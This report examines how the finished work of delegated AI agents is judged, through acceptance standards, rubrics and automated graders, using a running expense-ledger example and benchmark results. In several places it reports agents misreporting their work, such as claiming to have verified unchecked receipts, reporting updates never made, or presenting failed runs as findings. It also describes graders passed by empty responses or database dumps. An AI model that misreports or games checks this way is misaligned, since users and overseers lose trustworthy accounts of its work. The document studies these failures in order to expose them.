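# Reliability of AI agents in delegated multi-step work: defining and measuring the quality of finished work

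## Delegated multi-step work and its finished product

In delegated multi-step work, a person hands a whole task to an AI agent, which is an AI model that can act as well as write, for example by opening files, running programs and filling in forms. The person states a goal, the agent takes many steps towards it with little human checking in between, and the person receives a finished product, such as a change to a program, a corrected ledger or a report. Programming was an early use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, which found that users delegated a task in 27% of their interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2025 and in 39% by August. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists office work, enterprise operations and scientific research among the fields where people now delegate work to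 agents.

The person who receives the product usually did not watch the agent make it. Compared with earlier uses of AI, delegation makes it more pressing to ask whether the product is good enough to use and how anyone would find out.

### How delegation differs from answering and assisting

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* defines delegated work as work in which a user entrusts an AI system with multi-step changes to things that matter, such as documents, spreadsheets or code, "with limited human verification between steps". This limited checking is the main difference between delegation and older ways of using the same models.

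When a person asks a question-answering system what the company's hotel limit is, the system reads the material it receives but does not change it. The person sees the whole output and decides what to do with it. Xu and colleagues treat this as the minimal case of delegated work, provided that someone checks the answer. An agent that edits a ledger, by contrast, changes the material it is given, and much of what it does never appears in its closing message.

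Step-by-step assistance is closer to delegation. A coding assistant proposes a line, and the programmer accepts or rejects it before seeing the next. The assistant can be wrong quite often and still be useful, because the programmer sees each error as it is made and loses only a few seconds. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, their summary of a study of agent reliability, that assisting tools get a reliability "discount" because someone reviews the output. Delegated work doesn't get this discount, because by the time the person looks, the agent may have built forty later entries on an early mistake.

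The line between assistance and delegation is not sharp, though, because an agent may stop to ask its user to approve a plan or single actions. The agent is still assisting only if a person who could catch an error actually looks between steps, as when the user reads each request before approving it. A user who approves the fiftieth request unread has delegated the work, even though the agent still asks for approval.

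Delegation appeals to users because it saves time. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as a pattern in which the person specifies the workflow, takes no part in carrying it out and verifies the results selectively, but becomes disengaged from the output. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, point out that users may lack the expertise or the time to review the changes at all. Users also leave the agent to decide how to do the work. An instruction such as "fix this code" leaves most of the method open, and Mittal and colleagues observe that the agent therefore interprets the task, chooses the actions and decides how to report them.

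### The parts of an agent and the record of its work

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model reads the material it is given and proposes what to do next. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and carries out what it proposes. The simplest harness runs in a loop. It gives the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as to open a spreadsheet. The harness opens the spreadsheet and adds its contents to what the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, which the harness treats as the end of the work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave models a loop of this kind with 91 tools, including spreadsheet functions, mail and accounting software, and allowed at most 500 turns per task.

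Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing an agent tests the harness and the model together. The harness's contribution varies. Benchek and colleagues reran eight of their models in a more elaborate harness, based on one that the finance company Ramp uses internally. Scores rose by an average of only 1.2 percentage points, and only Grok-4.5's gain, 7.5 points, remained significant after statistical correction.

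A step is one action or edit by the agent within a task, and a trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps in one attempt. Benchek and colleagues instead count each turn of the model as a step. One attempt in their records has 19 turns but 41 tool uses, so step counts from different studies may not be comparable.

The deliverable is the finished product that the agent hands back, as distinct from what the agent says about it. Anthropic's engineers give the example of an agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A grader is the program, person or AI model that decides whether a deliverable passes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with graders, that researchers can use to compare agents. APEX-Accounting, for instance, has 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. Accounting experts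 wrote and solved the tasks, and an AI model grades the agents' answers against the experts' lists of requirements.

### What agents can take on in late 2026

Agents now take on far more than the chatbots and coding assistants of 2024 did. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as able to update customer records, draft research summaries, and install and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent performs by operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit evaluator METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work involved in AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

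A single job shows the quality of finished work better than a score does. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The agent built a website with a piece for each of the 35 major works on the syllabus, annotated poems with Auden's own published remarks, and used additional agents to check its claims against the sources. Mollick cross-checked the work, partly with other AI systems, and found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless" and the second was childish. The agent didn't notice faults like these itself, though it fixed them within minutes once Mollick pointed them out.

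Agents are weaker on tasks where nobody can specify the right result in advance. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried agents on its own daily work, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) concluded in *We tried to automate Epoch* that it would have rejected or revised every result had a human submitted it. They had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees in a November round with newer models.

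### An example: a year of expense claims

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to reconcile a year of expense claims. The agent receives a folder with 400 claims, the receipts (some scanned, some as emails), the company's travel policy, and a ledger spreadsheet with one line per claim. The manager wants the agent to match the claims to receipts, correct the ledger wherever an amount is wrong or a claim breaks the policy, and write a one-page memo on the changes and anything that still needs a decision. The agent must leave the original files unchanged.

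The agent lists the files, reads the policy and opens the ledger. Then it looks for each claim's receipt by name, date and amount. Most are easy to match, but a few are harder, such as a dinner in euros, two taxi rides at the same price on the same day, and a hotel bill for two employees. The agent applies the policy to each claim, edits a copy of the ledger, recomputes the totals and writes the memo. At three actions per claim, the matching and correcting alone take 1,200 steps, though an agent that writes a short program to match the easy claims in bulk might need a tenth of that. The deliverable is the corrected ledger and the memo, which must agree with each other.

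Researchers already test agents on similar work. One case in *OfficeTown* (2026) gives the agent 35 files and requires it to reconcile customer deposits, card clearing and vendor credits, explain the remaining differences, and identify the evidence still missing, again without altering the originals. In APEX-Accounting, 61 of the 160 tasks are reconciliations, each using about seven or eight files.

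The expense task can go wrong in at least five ways, and the manager would have to look in a different place to find each one.

- The memo gives a wrong total. The rejected claims come to $18,420 in the ledger and $18,240 in the memo. Adding up one column exposes the error.
- The agent deletes a valid entry. It takes the second taxi fare for a duplicate and removes it. The new ledger is still consistent with itself, so the manager has to compare it with the old one.
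- The agent misreads the policy. The hotel limit is $200 a night before tax, and the agent applies it to the price with tax, cutting thirty claims that were in order. No single line looks odd, because the mistake is the same in all of them.
- The agent settles a doubtful case and leaves it out of the memo. A client dinner lacks the guest list that the policy "normally" requires, and the agent allows it. That may even be the right decision, but the manager never learns that there was one to make.
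- The agent falsely states that it checked everything. It opened 310 receipts and wrote that it had verified all 400 claims. Only the trajectory shows the gap.

Benchek and colleagues publish a trajectory that shows how convincing a failed reconciliation can look. In the task, a law firm advances certain costs for its clients and records them in a separate account. The firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as ordinary expenses instead of in that account. The agent, which ran on the model Muse-Spark-1.1, compared the account with its supporting ledger, found zero in both, and reported that they reconciled. The only correction it proposed was a new label for three transactions worth $2,950. The two balances agreed because the fees were missing from both. The agent had retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the costs, and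 it took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed moving. Its answer met 11 of the 24 requirements on the experts' list.

Users also frequently complain about false reports of finished work. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used an AI model to identify 6,623 instances in which an agent departed from what its user expected. In 10.3% of these, the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Another 13.0% were violations of explicit instructions. The percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and the communities lean heavily towards programming. The researchers also excluded failures due to plain inability, such as a wrong total caused by bad arithmetic.

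### Three questions about the same agent

People who argue over whether agents are "reliable" often conflate three questions: whether the agent can do the task at all, whether it does so every time, and whether the person who delegated the task can tell when it has failed.

The first two differ when someone runs the same task more than once, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs even when its instructions do not. Benchek and colleagues had nine models attempt each task eight times. Muse-Spark-1.1 succeeded at least once on 21.5% of the tasks, the highest share of any model. The highest share for succeeding all eight times was 2.6%, by GPT-5.6-Sol. Both figures are low partly because the researchers selected tasks that three leading models had found hard, and stronger models have appeared since July 2026. The gap between the figures is more informative than their level. For the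 finance manager, one good ledger in a demonstration is evidence that the agent can do the job, but rather weak evidence that the next ledger will be good.

Whether the manager can notice a failure depends on the manager as much as on the agent. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users short written scenarios of failures and asked how serious each was and how easy to notice. Across 23 kinds of failure, users expected the more serious ones to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The study did not measure actual detection, and users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than users who had only found it plausible. In the expense example, too, the manager would quickly catch the wrong total but might never catch the misapplied hotel limit. Asking the agent is not much help either. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents built on 14 models how confident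 they were that they had solved each task. On one of two benchmarks, most models' stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

An agent that fails more often can be the better one to delegate to if it flags its failures. Suppose one agent gets 95 ledgers out of 100 right and delivers the other five with an equally confident memo, while a second gets only 80 right but correctly flags all 20 failures. With the second agent, the manager redoes 20 ledgers and uses the rest. With the first, the manager must either check all 100 or accept five wrong ones without knowing which they are.

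## What makes finished work acceptable

Counting how many ledgers an agent gets right requires an acceptance standard, which is the condition a deliverable must meet for the person who delegated it to use it as it is. Work can meet the standard and still have flaws. A memo that misspells the name of a hotel is acceptable if the finance manager would send it on anyway, but a ledger is not if the manager has to correct a total before anyone else can see it. The standard also depends on how the work will be used. Amounts rounded to the nearest dollar may be enough for an internal budget review, whereas an auditor needs the cents.

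### The instruction, the wish and the standard

An agent can follow its instruction exactly and still return unusable work. Suppose it overwrites every wrong amount in the expense ledger with the correct one, without marking the changes, and renumbers the claims consecutively from 1 to 400. Every amount is now right, and the instruction didn't rule out renumbering. But the company's accounting software uses the claim numbers to match each line to a payment, so it rejects the file, and the auditor can't see which amounts the agent changed. The manager didn't mention preserving claim numbers or marking changes because everyone in the finance department takes both for granted.

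Work can also break an instruction and still be acceptable. Few managers who asked an agent for a one-page memo would send it back because it ran three lines onto a second page.

Sometimes finished work has to meet a requirement that the person who delegated it could not have stated. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work with 50 environments and 1,789 files, includes a homeowner, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Owners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain from taxable income if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale, and the agent correctly concluded that both dates qualify. But it did not mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale were delayed long enough. A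 tax adviser who gave the same correct answer without mentioning that deadline would have done the job badly.

Finished work can be acceptable even if it doesn't give the delegator the result they hoped for. A manager may hope to close the year with no open claims. If seven claims lack the evidence to settle them, a ledger that leaves all seven open will disappoint the manager but still be fit to use. Nobody should sign a ledger in which the agent closed those claims by guessing their outcomes.

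A grader that has only the instruction therefore cannot apply the acceptance standard. Researchers who test finished work have to get the standard elsewhere, and they have done so in quite different ways.

### Usable without edits, or acceptable to a paying client

One way to judge whether finished work is acceptable is to ask people who know the job. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do. They collected 12,078 cases of these tasks and gave each case to five models from a pool of 41. Workers with experience of the task then scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would view it, producing more than 60,000 evaluations.

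An answer is acceptable if it scores 7 or more, which means that it is "useful as is". Scores of 4 to 6 mean that it helps but needs edits. An answer with a score of 7 "can be used as delivered and meets the minimum requirements of the task". An 8 means that it is also comparable to an average worker's output, and a 9 that it is better. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. About one answer in ten therefore scored exactly 7, which means that it was acceptable but not as good as an average worker's output.

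The share of usable answers varied by field, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial written part. The share was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long.

The 60% was measured under favourable conditions. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model expected AI to save at least a tenth of the time, and the models answered in text. Nobody had to rely on the answers afterwards. A worker who judges an answer by imagining a manager's reaction can spot a badly organised memo, but may well miss a wrong figure that shows up only when someone tries to pay a claim.

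*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard. An agent's work passes if it satisfies the client's brief as well as a professional's work did and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". The test uses 240 projects that professionals had already finished, mostly for freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the original brief and input files, and trained evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

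The three-point scale of the Remote Labor Index combines two conditions that the MIT scale keeps apart, whether a client would accept the work and whether it is as good as a professional's. A logo slightly worse than the professional's but still acceptable to the client could score a 7 on the MIT scale. It has no clear place on the Remote Labor Index scale, because the lowest grade covers work that a reasonable client would refuse and the next grade requires work as good as the professional's.

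In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the professionals received. Scale AI, which helped to build the index, sorted the failed submissions by fault, and many had more than one:

- 45.6% were below the quality that a client would accept.
- 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that broke off early or missing source files.
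- 17.6% had technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files.
- 14.8% were inconsistent from one file to another.

In one project, the client supplied an image of a ring and asked for a different cut of diamond. The agent ignored the image and submitted two newly generated rings that did not match each other. A client would notice this failure immediately, as they would an empty folder or a truncated video.

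Later agents' failures are harder to see. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than a year after the index appeared, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. One project called for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was untextured and misshapen. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier agents' rings, but its rounded prongs still looked unprofessional on closer inspection.

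Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from the harness rather than the models. For the newer round, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50. These changes make the test more like how a business would use the agents, but they also make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

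The 60% and 2.5% results come from models of roughly the same period, but the evaluators used different standards. The MIT evaluators judged written answers against a minimum, while the freelance evaluators opened finished files and compared them with a paid professional's work. The tasks also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from the standards. Neither figure measures "the share of work that AI can do", and quoting either without the standard used is misleading.

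### Every duty done and nothing forbidden done

Both standards concern only the product. But the finance manager also told the agent to leave the original files unchanged. An agent that overwrites them may still deliver a perfect ledger, but the manager would have no evidence to support it.

According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), an agent passes a simulated workday in the ORGWorld benchmark "only when all required responsibilities were completed and no prohibited action occurred". Software checks both conditions. The benchmark has 56 invented companies, each with nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent works a nine-hour day, handling routine requests and a project that involves several departments, and new tasks can arrive while it works. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days, which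 corresponds to 39 of the 56, and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Of the other 16 models, 13 passed fewer than 20%.

In ORGWorld, one missed duty fails the whole day. AutomationBench-AA, described in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, tests similar work in simulated business software but scores the share of a task's objectives that the agent completes without violating a guardrail. An agent that completes nine of ten duties and does nothing forbidden would score 90% by this rule but fail its day in ORGWorld. The more lenient rule suits an office where someone will notice the missed duty and finish it. A manager who delegates in order to stop watching needs something closer to ORGWorld's rule.

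Strict checks are also limited, because software can enforce only conditions that someone has written in a form it can test. A program can check whether the agent altered an original file, but it would have more trouble catching a false statement in a memo that the agent verified every claim.

### How a rubric is built and scored

Most tests of office work use a rubric, which is a list of separately scored requirements for one deliverable. A rubric falls between a single overall verdict and a set of software checks. Usually, a professional writes a realistic task and lists what a good result must contain, and a second professional reviews the list. A grader later marks each requirement as met or unmet.

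Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, a benchmark whose tasks come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each task has a prompt, a simulated workplace with many irrelevant files, and a rubric. The tasks went through several rounds of review, some of which used AI models to make them harder. Epoch AI is unsure how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

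For the expense task, a rubric might have 20 requirements. Some concern substance:

- The agent matches every receipt to the right claim.
- It applies the hotel limit to the price before tax.
- It keeps every valid entry.
- The totals in the memo agree with the ledger.
- The memo lists every doubtful case.
- The original files are unchanged.

The other 14 might concern form and completeness, for example that dates follow one format throughout, every column has a heading, the memo is no longer than a page, and claims are cited by number.

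In the simplest scoring, the grader marks each requirement 1 if the deliverable meets it and 0 if not, and the score is the average of the marks x₁ to xₙ, or (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. Whoever writes the rubric can also give the requirements weights w₁ to wₙ, and the score is then (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ).

Graders are more likely to agree when they use a rubric, because they judge whether the memo cites claims by number rather than whether it is a good memo. The marks also show where an agent went wrong. In the failed law-firm reconciliation, for instance, an expert can see what the agent overlooked from the 13 unmet requirements. Rubrics can also distinguish a mediocre agent from a hopeless one when both fail every task as a whole.

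A rubric's omissions are harder to spot. Rubrics normally list what a deliverable should contain, so they can miss invented facts. For its version of a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis therefore checks every deliverable against the source documents for invented content, in addition to applying the rubric. Some qualities are also hard to list. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for their freelance projects but abandoned them because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to an overall judgement with a written justification.

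### What Epoch AI expects of its staff

Epoch AI has tried both kinds of judgement on its own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February 2026 trial that relied on the judgement of one researcher, Anson Ho. Ho picked three tasks from the job and counted a task as done only if the product was "good enough for me to want to use it in practice".

None of the three attempts passed. Claude Code rebuilt the website of an economic model with more than forty parameters, and the site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article into a newsletter platform but made up the footnotes. The third task, writing an article, was the least clear-cut failure. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a first version, and Ho gave it two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all. The result was readable but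 had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again from scratch.

The Epoch Automation Reports turned this exercise into a larger test with rubrics. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the context a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch applies to its employees.

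In the October 2026 results from Hong and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric's requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did poorly even on the well-defined tasks.

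In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experiment like this may earn credit on a rubric for working code, a tidy chart and a clear summary, yet still mislead readers who trust the report. Good presentation makes this worse because it makes readers more likely to trust the report.

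The difference between rubric scores and acceptability was even clearer in the November round, which tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, according to Hong, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Despite that gap, neither met the employee standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the main findings. Two Claude models did analyse a data center as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, so the same work could pass one of Epoch's standards and fail another.

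Epoch now partly automates the basic chart-making that it dropped from this test, so a score of zero does not mean that agents can do none of its work. Dropping such tasks is sensible if the aim is to find out what agents still cannot do, but agents will always fail most of a test that drops tasks once they master them. To estimate how much of its work it could delegate, Epoch would have to put the mastered tasks back in.

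### Nineteen requirements out of twenty

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not necessarily mean an agent is 65% of the way to automation, partly because it may be meeting the easy requirements. The expense rubric shows that even an agent scoring 95% can be far from automation.

Suppose an agent delivers ledger A, which meets 19 of the 20 requirements. The receipts match, the totals agree, the columns have headings and the memo fits on a page. But the agent applied the hotel limit to the price with tax rather than the price before tax, so it cut thirty valid claims. If the manager acts on the ledger, the company will underpay its employees for all thirty. Comparing the memo with the ledger would not reveal the mistake, because both contain it.

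The manager could use Ledger B this afternoon, even though it meets only 16 requirements. Its dates are in two formats, one column has no heading, and the memo runs slightly over a page and cites claims by employee rather than by number.

A plain average scores the unusable ledger higher than the usable one, 95% to 80%. It gives every requirement equal weight, so a correct column heading can make up for a misread policy. The score also depends on how many separate requirements the author divided the list into. If the author added thirty more easy requirements and ledger A met them all, it would score 98% without being any better.

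One remedy is to make some requirements must-pass, so that a deliverable fails if it misses any of them. Another is to weight requirements by severity, so that serious faults lower the score more. The table applies both remedies to the two ledgers and to a third, ledger C, which meets the six substantive requirements but misses eight minor ones. In the weighted scores, each substantive requirement has a weight of 10 and each of the other 14 has a weight of 1.

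| Ledger | Requirements missed | Plain average | Weighted by severity | Must-pass rule | Could the manager use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The hotel limit | 95% | 86% | Fail | No |
| B | Four minor ones | 80% | 95% | Pass | Yes |
| C | Eight minor ones | 60% | 89% | Pass | Probably not: redoing the presentation is quicker than repairing it |

Weighting correctly ranks ledger B first. But ledger A still scores 86%, and an office with a pass mark of 85% would accept it. The ranking also depends on the weights someone chose. With a weight of 3 for the substantive requirements instead of 10, ledger A scores 91% and ledger B 88%, so ledger A wrongly ranks first again. Well-chosen weights would reflect what each error costs the company, which the author of a rubric seldom knows exactly.

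The must-pass rule rejects ledger A whatever the weights, but it accepts ledger C, which has too many faults even though none is serious on its own. Ho's article failed in the same way, because its small errors together made a rewrite necessary. A sensible rule for the expense task would therefore combine a short list of must-pass requirements with a minimum score on the rest. Even this helps only if whoever wrote the requirements foresaw what could go wrong. The renumbered claims would pass every requirement on the list of 20, because nobody thought to include "keep the claim numbers".

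The strictest option is to make every requirement must-pass. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports results under this rule for AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks modelled on projects that last several weeks. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements of any model, but it met all of them on just 3% of the tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model met half of the requirements. The 3% probably understates how much of the work was usable, since ledger B would also fail under this rule. The share of requirements met would overstate it, for the reasons that ledger A shows. A reader cannot tell where the usable share lies between these two figures without knowing which requirements were essential.

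An average over tasks also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An average of 65% could come from 65 perfect ledgers and 35 worthless ones, or from 100 ledgers that each miss about a third of the requirements. The manager could use the 65 perfect ledgers, given some way to tell them from the bad ones, but would have to repair every ledger in the second case. Epoch's results resemble the second case, which is visible only in the count of tasks that met the standard.

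### The objection that such standards are local

A critic can reasonably say that tests of this kind measure the evaluators' taste as much as the agents' ability. Epoch's designers like sparse charts, but another office might have published the crowded one. A different researcher might have kept the article that Ho threw away. The "reasonable client" in the Remote Labor Index is hypothetical, and the MIT evaluators had to imagine a manager.

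Defenders of these tests can reply that human work is judged the same way. Editors reject drafts for reasons they can only partly explain, and software maintainers turn down changes that pass every test. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, also relies on professionals' preferences. No universal standard exists for an expense memo, and the finance manager has never needed one to decide whether a junior accountant's memo was good enough. Someone deciding whether to delegate wants to know if the work will be accepted in the office that has to use it, and a standard that ignored that office's habits would not measure this.

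The reply is convincing for that decision. It works less well for comparing agents across studies or over time, which requires a constant standard. A grader who sees better work every month may become stricter or more lenient without noticing.

Subjective standards would be less worrying if different people applied them the same way. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but nearly all the work in their first round failed, so agreement would have been high even by chance. If two evaluators had each passed 2.5% of the projects at random, they would have agreed on about 95% of them (0.975² + 0.025²). The agreement rate is therefore little evidence of whether evaluators agree on borderline cases, which become more common as agents improve.

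The later Epoch tests also differ from how human work is judged, because they allowed no rounds of comments. An employee's first draft often comes back with comments, and nobody concludes that the employee cannot do the job. Ho allowed the article two rounds, as a colleague's draft would get. Epoch's verdict on the October results, "rejected or revised", covers both a report that needs an hour's attention and one that is unusable. The MIT scale separates these cases by giving 4 to 6 to work that needs edits and 1 to 3 to work that needs substantial or complete redoing.

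To keep a local standard from being arbitrary, the finance manager can write down the must-pass requirements before seeing the agent's ledger, so that a polished memo doesn't lead the manager to relax them. The manager can then apply the same list to a ledger that an accountant prepared, without knowing who prepared each one. If the accountant's ledger also fails, the list is stricter than the standard the office applies in practice, and the manager should correct it before using it to judge the agent.

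## Automatic checks and the work they wrongly pass

Once the finance manager has a written list of must-pass requirements, a program can check some of them. The check takes seconds, costs almost nothing and returns the same result on the same ledger every time. According to Xu and colleagues, tests of agents use programs to match an answer, run the product, or check the files and systems the agent leaves behind. All three methods miss some of the faults in the expense example.

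### What a program can compare

Exact-match grading compares a short answer with a stored one. If the correct total for rejected claims is $18,420, the program looks for that figure in the memo and catches the agent that wrote $18,240. It doesn't check how the agent reached the figure, so it passes a ledger in which two errors cancel out. It may also reject a correct total in a different format, such as "18420.00" instead of "18,420". A looser version accepts any text that contains the right answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this version can pass a response that negates the answer or lists every possible one. On a few tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service work, an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

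A state comparison checks what the agent changed. The program compares the delivered ledger with the expected one, line by line, so it catches the deleted taxi fare. It can also compare the original files with copies made beforehand. But it catches damage only in the places it compares, and it needs a list of every acceptable result. An agent could reasonably either allow the client dinner without a guest list or leave it open, but a comparison with a single expected ledger rejects one of these decisions.

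In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the expected final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed these tasks and scored 38%, while a working agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Coding benchmarks mostly check an agent's program by running it. A unit test runs one piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. If the agent writes a program to apply the hotel limit of $200 before tax, a test can give it a room that costs $190 before tax and $215 with tax, and require it to allow the claim. That test catches a program that wrongly applies the limit to the total after tax, but the same program passes if every test uses a bill without tax. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips,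 had a similar gap. It ran each program on random numbers but never varied the size or layout of the data, and Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Each method also relies on someone working out the right result in advance. If the person who wrote the expected ledger also misread the hotel limit, the program passes the thirty wrong cuts and fails an agent that left those claims alone.

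### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a deliverable that the grader passes although it does not meet the acceptance standard, and a false fail is one that the grader rejects although it does. Whether a pass is false depends on how the deliverable will be used. Tangled code that gives correct results is a false pass for a team that must maintain it for years, but not for someone who will run it once.

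How far a pass can be trusted depends on three numbers: the share *a* of all work that is acceptable, the share *s* of acceptable work that passes, and the share *f* of unacceptable work that passes. Then

share of passed work that is acceptable = *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Suppose that 40 of 100 ledgers are good, and that the check passes 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It passes 38 good ledgers and 18 bad ones, so about 32% of the ledgers will be bad if a manager uses every one that passes. The check also rejects two good ledgers.

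The same check is much less informative when most of the work is bad. In the table, *s* stays at 95% and the other two numbers vary.

| Share of work that is acceptable | Share that passes (*f* = 30%) | Acceptable share of passed work (*f* = 30%) | Acceptable share of passed work (*f* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | 26% | 51% |
| 40% | 56% | 68% | 86% |
| 80% | 82% | 93% | 97% |

A manager who wants to trust a pass gains far more from reducing false passes than from reducing false fails. When 40% of the work is acceptable, lowering *f* from 30% to 10% raises the acceptable share of passed work from 68% to 86%. Raising *s* from 95% to 100% while *f* stays at 30% raises that share only to 69%.

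The overall pass rate *p* equals *f* + *a*(*s* − *f*), which in this example is 0.30 + 0.65*a*. An agent that never produced an acceptable ledger would score 30%, and a 10-point increase in *a* would raise the pass rate by only 6.5 points. If both error rates are known, the true share of acceptable ledgers can be calculated as *a* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), which here is (0.56 − 0.30)/0.65, or 40%.

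In practice, *f* is hard to measure because someone has to examine work that has already passed. It can also differ between agents, since it depends on the mistakes an agent makes as well as on the check.

### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

The evaluator METR has twice examined code that had passed automatic tests. Its *Research Update* of August 2025 used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, which came from the programmers' original changes. It passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none could be merged into the project without further changes.

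Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that fixing each one would take an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work had taken.

Four attempts are too few to show how often tests pass unusable code. Even if half of all test-passing changes were ready to merge, a random sample of four would have a one in 16 chance of including none that were. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and they did not maintain the projects themselves.

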